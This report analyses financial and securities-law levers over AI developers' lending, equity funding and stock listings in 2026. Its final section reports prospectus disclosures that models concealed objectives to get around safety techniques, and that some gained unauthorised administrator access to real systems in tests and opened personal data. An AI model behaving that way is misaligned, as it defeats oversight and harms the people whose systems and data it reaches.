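A leveraged loan goes to a company that owes a lot relative to its earnings, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on these loans. The guidance (Federal Register, 2013) measures debt against EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. By one common definition, a loan is leveraged if the borrower's total debt is more than four times its EBITDA.

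Each bank had to write its own definition of leveraged lending, limit how much it would lend and how much of that it would keep, and test how its loans would fare in a downturn. The regulators added that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They also said examiners usually accept that a borrower can repay if it can pay off all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years.

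A company with $100 million of EBITDA and $650 million of debt at 8% interest would pay $52 million in interest in the first year. To repay half the debt in seven years, it would need another $46 million a year on average, which would leave almost nothing for taxes or new equipment. Its debt is above six times EBITDA, and it would probably fail the repayment test too.

The guidance's standards applied both to loans a bank kept and to loans it arranged and then sold. If they had covered only the loans it kept, a bank could have continued to arrange weak loans and sell them to other investors. The regulators expected the guidance to affect about 75 institutions, most of them very large.

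### Why banks complied late

Guidance isn't law, so its effect depends on examiners. They grade a bank's loans from "pass" down to "loss" and can criticise the bank for making loans that deserve a low grade. For more than a year after March 2013, the guidance had little visible effect on lending.

In November 2014 the regulators clarified their guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. They wrote that a bank's policies should deter it from making any leveraged loan that deserved a rating below "pass" from the start. This applied to every slice of a loan, whether or not the bank planned to sell it.

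Regulators also denied that six times EBITDA was a "bright line", but lenders treated it as one. In SFNet's *What a Lender Needs to Know*, an interviewee named Ganz recalls that it became "sort of a red line" and that banks expected examiners to enforce the guidance like a rule. According to the LSTA, a trade association for the loan market, publicised punishments in 2014 persuaded bankers to follow the guidance more strictly.

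Regulated banks' share of new speculative-grade term loans fell noticeably only after the clarification. General principles alone had achieved little. Banks responded to examiners once they had seen other banks punished and believed their loans had to meet a numerical threshold.

### Where the loans went

Kim, Plosser and Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (2018) that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarification. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds and finance companies. The nonbanks didn't appear to have laxer lending standards than the banks they replaced.

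The nonbanks did, however, borrow more from banks. Kim and colleagues say only that the nonbanks "possibly" used this money to make the leveraged loans, and a growing fund might well borrow for other reasons.

Suppose a regulator restricts bank lending, and a bank turns down a $100 million loan that a private credit fund then makes. The fund raises half the money from its investors and borrows the other half from a bank. The borrower still gets $100 million, and banks still have $50 million at stake, though the fund's investors would take the first losses. The restriction has given banks some protection but has not reduced how much the borrower can spend.

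The regulators had foreseen this route. Under the clarification, a bank that lent to a fund holding leveraged loans had to count its own loan as leveraged. But a bank that only bought securities from such a fund did not have to follow the guidance.

### The 2017 ruling and the withdrawal

The guidance also had a legal weakness. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, which can overturn it through a fast-track vote. The regulators hadn't sent the guidance because they didn't consider it a rule. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether it was one.

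GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) concluded that the Act covered the guidance because it was a general statement of policy, even though it wasn't binding. The regulators still never submitted it to Congress. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), members of a House committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had kept enforcing the guidance after GAO's decision.

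The OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew the interagency guidance on leveraged lending on December 5, 2025. They called it overly restrictive and blamed it for pushing this lending to nonbanks, which fits what Kim and colleagues found. They replaced its tests with eight general principles that let each bank decide what counts as a leveraged loan. The Fed had not withdrawn the guidance when White & Case published *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

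Regulators also promised to ask for public comment before issuing more guidance on the subject. If they treated AI loans the same way, borrowers would have months to sign loans before new limits took effect, and Congress could then overturn the limits.

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) told banks to consider the damage that poorly made loans could do to their reputations. According to a note on the guidance, the Fed dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025. Its examiners therefore can no longer discourage a loan to an AI developer on the grounds that the public might blame the bank for funding it.

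### Evidence from capital requirements

Neither the guidance nor its withdrawal gives a replacement rate, but a British episode comes closer to giving one. From 1998 to 2007 Britain's financial regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. The requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches in Britain, whose capital was the responsibility of supervisors in the banks' home countries.

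Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) used this difference in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its loan growth fell by roughly six to eight percentage points. Foreign branches that competed with the affected banks lent more, which offset about a third of the reduction.

That third is a minimum because the estimate leaves out bond sales and nonbank loans, which borrowers could also have used. The branches were already in Britain, so the study shows borrowers switching lenders within the country, not lending moving abroad.

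Rustom Irani and colleagues (2021) studied nonbanks directly in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*. They used a confidential American register of loans shared by several lenders to compare banks that held parts of the same loan at the same time. Because these banks had all lent to the same borrower, the borrower's troubles couldn't explain differences between them. The economists also used unexpected details of the capital rules introduced after the 2008 crisis, which affected some banks more than others.

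Banks with less capital kept less of their loans, especially loans that needed more capital, and nonbanks took over the share that banks gave up. The replacement rate for these loans is close to one because the borrower already has the money and only the lender changes. The result is less informative about new loans, which a bank might refuse before anyone else has agreed to lend.

Money that replaces bank loans can also disappear in a crisis. In 2008, borrowers had more trouble renewing loans from nonbanks that depended on unstable funding. A developer that borrows from such a lender instead of a bank may build its data center and then be unable to refinance it.

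### How AI loans differ

AI loans are far larger than the ones in these studies. In 2013 the regulators noted that most leveraged loans exceeded $50 million. The debt behind Meta's Hyperion campus is more than 500 times that amount. A single fund could take over a $50 million loan, but it might take dozens of lenders to replace the banks in a deal the size of Hyperion's.

Chips are also harder to value as collateral than an established company. Lenders can estimate what a company is worth from the prices of similar companies, but they have to guess how quickly chips will age. This probably leaves fewer lenders to replace the banks, at least for borrowers without a strong customer or a supplier's guarantee.

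Other lenders may also have less capacity to replace banks than they did after 2014, when nonbanks took over part of an established market. A restriction on banks' AI lending would send borrowers to investors who already buy about five times as much new AI debt a year as they did in 2023. When QTS tried to borrow in November, some of these investors could not take on any more.

On the other hand, AI borrowers have richer partners. CoreWeave has had a customer prepay billions of dollars, and Anthropic has had a supplier guarantee its debts. A typical company with a leveraged loan had no such help, so borrowers like these could replace bank loans faster than companies did after 2014.

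A copy of the 2013 guidance would also miss many AI loans. If CoreWeave's EBITDA is 60% of the revenue it expects for 2026, its debt is about 5.9 times EBITDA. Under the clarification, banks had to count money that lenders had committed but not yet paid out, so CoreWeave's debt would probably exceed six times EBITDA. But the subsidiary in the earlier chip loan example borrows $1 billion and earns $370 million a year after running costs, so its debt is only 2.7 times its earnings, and it repays everything in five years.

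An examiner who looked only at the subsidiary would have little to criticise, but one who treated its loan as part of CoreWeave's total debt might object. The clarification gave some support for that objection, because it said a loan secured on specific assets still counted as leveraged if it was part of a larger debt structure. Loans on buildings would mostly have been unaffected, because the regulators didn't expect banks to count most commercial property loans as leveraged.

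The evidence suggests a replacement rate between one third and nine tenths when a restriction applies only to banks. The lower figure is the British minimum and would suit a sudden restriction when other lenders have little money to spare. The rate could be even lower for weak borrowers. The upper figure is a judgement based on the American evidence and suits a slow restriction when investors are keen to lend.

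If banks supply all the project and data-center finance on Hepp's map and none of the other loans, their direct loans account for about 6% to 11% of AI spending in 2026. The table shows the effect of a rule that halved those loans while total spending was otherwise doubling every year.

| Replacement rate | Cut in total spending | Delay in spending growth |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0–3.7% | 11–20 days |
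| Two thirds | 1.0–1.8% | 5–10 days |
| Nine tenths | 0.3–0.6% | 2–3 days |

Even the largest of these delays is under three weeks. Banks' direct loans are too small a share of the money for restricting them to cause much longer delays, although a restriction could still stop a particular campus.

### Bank money that remains in AI lending

The biggest banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure, and direct project loans are only part of it. A supervisor who could restrict all of that exposure would have a far stronger lever than one who could restrict only data center loans.

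In Hepp's severe scenario, all lenders together lose at most $140 billion on AI debt. In June, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026) put a 6% reduction in the capital that the eight largest American banks must hold at $60 billion, which implies a total requirement of about $1 trillion. If these eight banks bore the whole loss, which they wouldn't, it would equal about 14% of their required capital. That would hurt them, but it doesn't prove that they are in danger, so it is a weak basis for an emergency restriction.

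Within this exposure, credit lines to other lenders matter most for replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* puts banks' commitments to nonbank financial firms at $2.6 trillion at the end of 2025, including money not yet drawn. Private equity, private credit and business development companies account for about a quarter of that, or $650 billion. Commitments to that group grew by 17% in a year.

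These figures depend heavily on how the Fed classifies borrowers. When it improved its method, reported commitments to the group rose by $261 billion, about 40% of the new total, because it had been counting many of these funds under other headings. Its data also don't separate funds that lend to AI companies from funds that lend to other businesses.

Capital rules give banks a reason to lend through funds. American rules generally count the full value of a loan to an ordinary company when setting a bank's capital requirement, but may count as little as 20% of a senior loan to a vehicle that pools other loans. Suppose a bank needs $10 of capital for every $100 counted. If it lends $100 million directly to a data center, it needs $10 million of capital. If it instead lends $60 million to a vehicle that qualifies for the 20% treatment, and investors supply the other $40 million, the data center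 still gets $100 million but the bank needs only $1.2 million of capital.

A higher charge on direct AI loans alone would make the indirect route more attractive. Regulators could prevent this by applying the same charge to a bank's share of any AI loans held by the funds it finances. In the earlier example, the fund raised half its money from a bank. If banks stopped financing such loans and the fund found no other lender, it could lend only half as much. A replacement rate of two thirds would then fall to one third, doubling the effect of the restriction. However, regulators often don't know what each fund owns, and they would need to know this to apply the charge.

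The Fed's stress tests might offer a simpler way to do this. Each year the Fed estimates how much the largest banks would lose in an imagined crisis, and uses the result to set part of their capital requirements. The Fed could use an AI scenario in which chip prices collapse and several labs default, and count losses on credit lines as well as direct loans.

Suppose a bank has $50 billion of AI loans and the stress test assumes a 20% loss on them. If the test raises the bank's capital requirement by the full $10 billion, the bank pays $1 billion more a year at the 10% cost of capital assumed earlier. To recover that from the AI loans, it would have to raise their interest rates by two percentage points, which would give many borrowers a reason to switch to private credit. A bank with plenty of spare capital might raise its rates by much less.

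The largest banks passed the Fed's 2026 stress tests, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. Those tests assumed a severe recession, which would not necessarily hurt the same borrowers as a collapse in demand for AI.

The stress tests have since become harder to use as a lever. In September, the Fed voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to seek public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). In the example, averaging would cut the first year's increase from two percentage points to one. The comment process would also give banks time to sell AI loans or move them into funds before the test.

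### Looser bank rules in 2026

These changes are part of a wider loosening of American bank rules. The $60 billion reduction in Barr's speech combines the effects of changes that regulators had made or proposed by June, including a smaller capital surcharge for the largest banks. In Britain, the Bank of England's financial policy committee also lowered its benchmark for the banking system's main capital requirement in December 2025, from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets.

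The American reduction will hardly change the price of an AI loan. A bank that needed $10 of capital for a $100 loan would now need $9.40, saving it about 6 cents a year. The reduction could have a much larger effect on how much banks can lend. At $10 of capital per $100 loan, $60 billion of capital supports $600 billion of lending, more than all the loans on Hepp's map. But banks may pay much of the money to shareholders instead, and AI companies would get only part of any new lending.

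Weaker supervision may matter more than lower capital requirements, because the 2013 guidance worked mainly through examiners. Barr says that by the end of 2025, examiners' formal demands that the largest banks fix problems had fallen to about half their 2024 level. According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the two agencies told examiners in August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners could still challenge a large, badly made loan to an AI company, but it would be much harder for them to discourage a whole class of loans that borrowers are repaying on time.

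Barr opposed the changes to large banks' rules and rejects the argument that banks need lighter rules to compete with private credit. Barr argues that nonbanks might respond to lighter bank rules by taking more risk, and that their losses could reach banks through credit lines. Barr would rather regulate unsafe practices at nonbanks more strictly. The OCC and FDIC drew nearly the opposite lesson from the 2013 guidance, which they believe pushed lending beyond supervisors' reach.

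Barr's approach would more clearly help someone who wants to restrain AI developers, because it would leave borrowers with fewer places to borrow. The agencies' approach would probably give AI companies more credit in the short run. But if it moves loans from private funds back to banks, banks will hold a larger share of AI companies' debt, and a later restriction on bank lending would affect more of their borrowing.

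## Venture investors and the regulated institutions behind them

A lab that can't get a loan can try to sell shares instead. Shareholders can't normally ask for their money back, so a later rule can't take away what the lab has already raised. But many of the buyers are funds that invest other people's money, and some of that money comes from pension plans, insurers and banks, which regulators can influence.

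### The latest rounds

Most of the money investors put into independent labs in 2026 went to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) announced their spring rounds, and KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists Anthropic's earlier rounds.

| Lab and month | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | $380 billion | Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue |
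| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | Venture and growth funds such as Sequoia and Altimeter, with $15 billion from hyperscalers |
| OpenAI, November | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX |
| Anthropic, November | $26 billion | Same share price as its stock-market listing | Seven technology companies, mostly suppliers |

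The last row is a private sale that Anthropic (2026) made alongside its listing, which raised another $91.6 billion for the company. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

Other labs work on a much smaller scale. The French lab Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 without a product to sell.

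Three companies pledged 90% of the money in OpenAI's March round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. An investor that a lab couldn't easily replace could use the same kind of condition to slow the lab down, for example by holding back payment until outside auditors had approved its safety tests.

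OpenAI wanted to raise up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation in its November round, but investors had lost some of their enthusiasm. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports the first $11 billion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts the later total at $15 billion. The lower valuation dilutes OpenAI's owners only slightly more, because raising the full $30 billion would take 2.4% of the company instead of 2%. It will matter more if investors never provide the other $15 billion because, as with loans, a limit on the amount affects a lab more than a moderately worse price.

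### From a pension plan to a lab

Suppose a state pension plan commits $100 million to a $2 billion growth fund, which buys shares in large private companies. The plan becomes a limited partner, an investor that commits money to a fund but doesn't choose its investments. The fund's manager asks for the money in stages over about five years and may hold the investments for ten years or longer. If the manager puts $200 million into an AI lab, the plan supplies $10 million of it.

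The plan's trustees then decide that they don't want to fund frontier AI, but they have few ways to act on this:

- They can refuse the manager's next request for money. The contract usually punishes this severely, often by taking away part of the plan's existing stake.
- They can sell the stake, normally with the manager's consent. The buyer takes over the remaining payments, and the lab keeps the money it already has.
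- They can sit out some investments, if they negotiated that right before they joined. The manager can then often ask the other partners for more.

A limited partner that helps run a fund can lose its legal protection from the fund's debts, which is another reason for trustees to stay out of individual deals.

The trustees have more influence when the manager raises its next fund, typically two to four years after the last one. They can refuse to invest, or invest only if the contract excludes certain labs. If they refuse, the next $2 billion fund will be 5% smaller unless someone else replaces their money. Popular managers often turn investors away, so other investors may replace nearly all the money that one pension plan withholds. A large group of plans would be harder to replace.

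AI labs raise money more often than venture firms raise new funds. Anthropic raised money four times in the fourteen months to November 2026. At that pace, a pension plan that waited three years for the next fund could miss about ten rounds.

Even the manager may have little say over the lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company gets 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect most of the board. Suppliers' shares mostly carry no votes. An investor's main power over such a company is to refuse to buy its shares.

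### What each institution may do

The pension law ERISA requires trustees of company plans to diversify investments and act in members' interest, which the Supreme Court held in 2014 means their financial interest. Trustees could therefore reject a fund because it has too much money in one lab or because they think labs are overpriced. It would be harder for them to legally justify rejecting a profitable fund only because they feared what AI might do to the world.

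If plans under ERISA own at least 25% of any class of a fund's interests, the fund's manager also takes on ERISA's duties. Many venture funds avoid this by qualifying as a "venture capital operating company". To qualify, a fund must have at least half of its investments in companies where it has a contractual right to influence management, and it must use that right in at least one of them each year. A letter that lets the fund consult executives and inspect the books is often enough to establish the right. Such rights give investors some access to a lab but don't let them stop a training run.

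ERISA doesn't cover state and city pension plans, so legislatures can give them other instructions. The University of California's investment office, which manages the university's pension and endowment money, invested directly in OpenAI's March funding round. A state could forbid such purchases, but existing bans on investing in other industries often exempt private funds. Florida's 2007 law on companies active in Sudan and Iran, for example, only requires the state's pension fund to ask private equity managers to consider selling their stakes in those companies.

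**Endowments** have more freedom. Most states' laws let a charity consider its own purposes as well as returns, so a university could more easily refuse on ethical grounds to fund AI, though it would still be a limited partner in its existing funds.

**Life insurers** already face a basic capital charge of 30% on venture funds, or $30 for every $100 invested, compared with about $0.66 for an A+ bond. In 2024 regulators raised the charge on the riskiest slices of asset-backed securities from 30% to 45%. The same increase for venture funds would mean an insurer needed an extra 1.5 percentage points of return a year, at the cost of capital assumed earlier. That is a lot for a bond but not for shares in a lab whose valuation more than doubled between February and May.

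The Volcker rule, part of a 2010 law, bars **banks** from owning stakes in most private funds. In 2020 regulators exempted some venture funds. An exempt fund must put at least 80% of its money into qualifying investments, mainly shares it buys directly from private companies, and can borrow very little. A growth fund that mostly buys shares from a lab's employees wouldn't qualify. Because regulators created this exemption, they could narrow it without Congress, but they would have to ask for public comment first.

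**Mutual funds** have no limited partners and can buy a lab's shares directly. Asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price took part in the spring funding rounds of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The SEC lets an ordinary mutual fund hold at most 15% of its assets in investments that are hard to sell, which include most private companies' shares. Tightening that limit would reduce mutual funds' purchases of OpenAI's shares but hardly affect their purchases of Anthropic's, which now trade on an exchange.

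A limited partner may fund the same lab in more than one way, such as by holding its shares through a venture fund and lending to its data centers through a private credit fund. In advice published by Chicago Booth, Hepp recommends that limited partners press managers to disclose which companies ultimately stand behind their investments. Trustees who want to stop funding a lab would need the same information.

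### How much comes from regulated institutions

Public data don't show how much of the labs' equity comes from pension plans, insurers and banks. Larger private equity managers have to tell the SEC roughly what share of each fund belongs to each type of investor, and the SEC publishes totals. Managers that run only venture funds are exempt from this requirement and file a shorter public form, which gives the shares belonging to foreigners and to other funds but not the shares belonging to pension plans or insurers.

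The labs name dozens of investors in their announcements but rarely say how much each one paid, and a fund's name doesn't show whose money the fund invests.

The announcements do give upper limits, though. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation*, investors other than the three largest put $12 billion into OpenAI's March round. About $3 billion of that came from individuals who bought through banks. That leaves at most $9 billion, or 7% of the round, for all venture funds, asset managers, sovereign funds and pension investors combined.

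The limit for Anthropic's May round is much higher. Hyperscalers supplied $15 billion and other investors supplied the remaining $50 billion, or 77%, though some of that came from sovereign funds and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

Across the two rounds, regulated institutions and their funds supplied at most $59 billion of $187 billion, or 32%. If they supplied half of that maximum, a rule blocking all of their investment would have reduced the total the labs raised by about 5%, assuming the labs replaced two thirds of the blocked money. This calculation leaves out banks that lend to the labs' shareholders.

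### SoftBank's loans

SoftBank has borrowed much of the money it needs for its investment in OpenAI. In June it sought a $6 billion margin loan, a loan secured on shares. The deal stalled because lenders questioned the valuations of private AI companies, according to The American Bazaar's *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing* (2026). OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so a lender can't check their price every day or sell them quickly.

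SoftBank returned in July with a larger request, for $10 billion, and offered a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The guarantee would let lenders claim on SoftBank itself if the shares didn't cover the debt.

The guarantee apparently worked, since a subsidiary of SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 signed the loan on August 5 with lenders that included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho and Apollo, according to *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议* ("SoftBank's $10 billion loan agreement") by the Chinese finance column 赛道趋势合集 (2026). Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that SoftBank arranged a further $11.87 billion for two years from around 20 banks in September.

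The loans total almost $22 billion, nearly three quarters of what SoftBank promised OpenAI in March. Some of the money may have replaced older debt, but the total is still more than twice the $9 billion that all the funds and institutions could have put into that round. Regulated finance may therefore be tied to OpenAI more through SoftBank's lenders than through limited partners.

A bank supervisor would still find these loans hard to restrict. The September loan averages less than $600 million per bank, far below a large bank's limit for one borrower. Japanese authorities supervise Mizuho, and Apollo isn't a bank. The lenders' own reluctance in June delayed SoftBank by only about two months.

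A restriction could have more effect in 2028, when the September loan comes due. If SoftBank couldn't refinance, it might have to sell OpenAI shares. OpenAI would keep the money SoftBank had paid, but it would have to compete with one of its largest owners for buyers if it sold new shares.

### Replacing these investors

Suppliers could replace much of the money from funds. By October, Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion beyond what it had already invested, and Google up to $30 billion beyond its initial $10 billion. Together, these promises match the $50 billion that investors other than hyperscalers put into the May round, although Google may have invested some of the promised money in November. Amazon also has a commercial reason to invest, because Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. As with other circular deals, that reason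 would weaken if demand for AI fell.

Customers are a less promising source of money. OpenAI had just over 50 million ChatGPT subscribers in March. To raise an extra $9 billion a year from them, it would have to charge each one about $15 more a month, and many would probably leave. Competition is already pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Businesses could pay in advance, as CoreWeave's customers do, but the lab would then collect less from them later.

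Anthropic's revenue has nearly caught up with its operating expenses. In the third quarter it took in $17 billion and had expenses of $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge. At that rate, it could pay for its present operations without new investors.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is $68 billion. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter, it would reach $90 billion a year within three quarters, but Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs.

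Anthropic has plenty of time to close the gap. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the November share sales added nearly $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover almost three years of the $90 billion annual payments without any revenue. If limited partners stopped funding AI now, Anthropic might not be affected until 2029.

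OpenAI depends more on investors. Its revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and about $2 billion a month by March 2026, when it was still losing money. The March round equaled about five years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI could do without the funds' $9 billion, less than five months' revenue, but not without Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

A lab like Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when it raised its $2 billion, can't fall back on revenue. Restricting limited partners would therefore do the most damage to new labs and the least to Anthropic, which is already at the frontier.

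## Securities law and developers that are listed or preparing to list

Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since November 19, 2026. A listed company has to publish its finances and risks, and the SEC and the courts can punish it for misleading investors. Securities law therefore applies to the developer itself, while bank and insurance rules apply only to those who finance it.

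### Which developers have listed

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Public reports to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Listed in the US for years | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | Listed on Nasdaq in 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq on November 19 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft at the SEC | Not yet |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Yes, under lighter rules for foreign companies |
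| Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong, the last two since January 2026 | No |

SpaceX bought xAI from Elon Musk and its other owners in February, a few months before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, so SpaceX's capital expenditure that quarter was almost $20 billion.

OpenAI sent the SEC its draft in June (AP, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that safety and alignment work should come first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article also reports that investors had shown less interest in OpenAI's private shares than the company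 expected, so safety may not be its only reason to wait.

### How Anthropic went public

1. **Draft.** On June 1 Anthropic confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks to investors. Anthropic said the draft gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC finished its review.
2. **Staff comments.** SEC staff read a draft and send written questions. They might ask how a company calculates a revenue figure, or why it has left out a risk. The company amends the draft until the staff have no more questions.
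3. **Public filing.** Anthropic published the statement on October 26. A company has to do this at least 15 days before its road show, the tour in which managers pitch the shares to large investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains.
4. **Amendments.** On November 2 Anthropic added its third-quarter results. On November 10, exactly 15 days after the public filing, it added a price range of $70 to $78 a share.
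5. **Effectiveness.** The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, which allowed the sale to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 that day, and trading began the next morning.
6. **Regular reports.** Anthropic now has to publish annual and interim accounts, and announce certain events, such as a serious cyberattack on its systems, within four business days. No item on that list covers a model that behaves dangerously in a test.

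The process took 170 days, but the public could read the filing for only the last 23 of them.

If a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue. Anthropic would be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated carefully, so the 22 underwriters named on the cover had their own reasons to check what Anthropic wrote.

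### What a company avoids by staying private

A private company can sell any amount of unregistered shares to institutions and wealthy people. It sends the SEC a short notice that includes the size of the sale but almost no information about the company's finances or risks. Buyers get whatever other information they can negotiate. They can sue for fraud, but they usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

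A company has to start publishing reports, even if it hasn't listed its shares, once it has more than $10 million of assets and either 2,000 registered owners of one class of shares or 500 who don't count as sophisticated investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count toward the limit, and a fund with thousands of investors normally counts as one owner, so OpenAI could probably stay below the limit for years.

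Even if the SEC could keep a lab off the stock exchange, the lab wouldn't necessarily raise less money. Investors promised OpenAI $122 billion in its private funding round in March, more than the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering. A lab as well known as OpenAI might be able to raise privately nearly all the money it would have raised by listing.

### What the SEC can and cannot stop

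The SEC can demand more disclosure, delay a defective filing and sue a deceptive company. It can't reject a company because its product is dangerous, and tobacco companies and weapons makers do list their shares. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a standard notice that no regulator "has approved or disapproved of these securities", and telling investors otherwise is a crime.

Some American states used to block share offerings they judged not good enough for their residents. In 1980 Massachusetts kept its residents out of Apple's first public offering because officials considered the shares too risky at the offering price. Congress took this power away in 1996 for shares on national exchanges. States had used it to judge whether shares were a fair deal for the buyer, not whether products such as Apple's computers were safe.

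The SEC also has less power to delay a listing than it appears to. A registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the company asks to wait. Nearly every company asks, including Anthropic, because going ahead with the staff's questions unanswered is risky. But the travel-software company Navan used the 20-day rule to list during the government shutdown of 2025. If the SEC finds a statement misleading, it can suspend the offering after a hearing, but it must lift the suspension once the company corrects the statement. The SEC therefore has less power to stop an offering by a lab that discloses that its models might cause a catastrophe than by one that hides it.

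Stock exchanges have somewhat more freedom to refuse a company. Nasdaq can do so to protect investors, although it competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings. Hong Kong's exchange accepts only companies whose business it considers suitable for listing. China's securities regulator can also block a Chinese company from listing abroad or in Hong Kong if the authorities decide that the listing would endanger national security. Chinese officials could use these powers against a lab they thought reckless, but the SEC has no equivalent.

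The SEC could try to write a rule requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests and incidents. It would have to show that investors need the information, and its 2024 rule on disclosing climate risks is a discouraging precedent. Opponents sued at once, the SEC suspended the rule within weeks, and a year later it stopped defending the rule in court. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) calls for a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors, which Congress would probably have to require.

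### What the filings say about safety

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing used 93 of its 335 pages for risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The best-known passage warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this concern among its own staff. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

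Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

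The November 2 amendment added a warning about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic expected that AI might soon speed up the company's research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

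None of these passages requires Anthropic to make its models safer or to slow down. Risk factors mostly protect the company that writes them, because an investor who was warned of a risk can hardly claim that the company hid it. Anthropic can also rewrite its scaling policy, but it can't mislead investors about it. If Anthropic told investors that it followed the policy while skipping tests the policy required, they could sue, provided that a reasonable investor would have cared.

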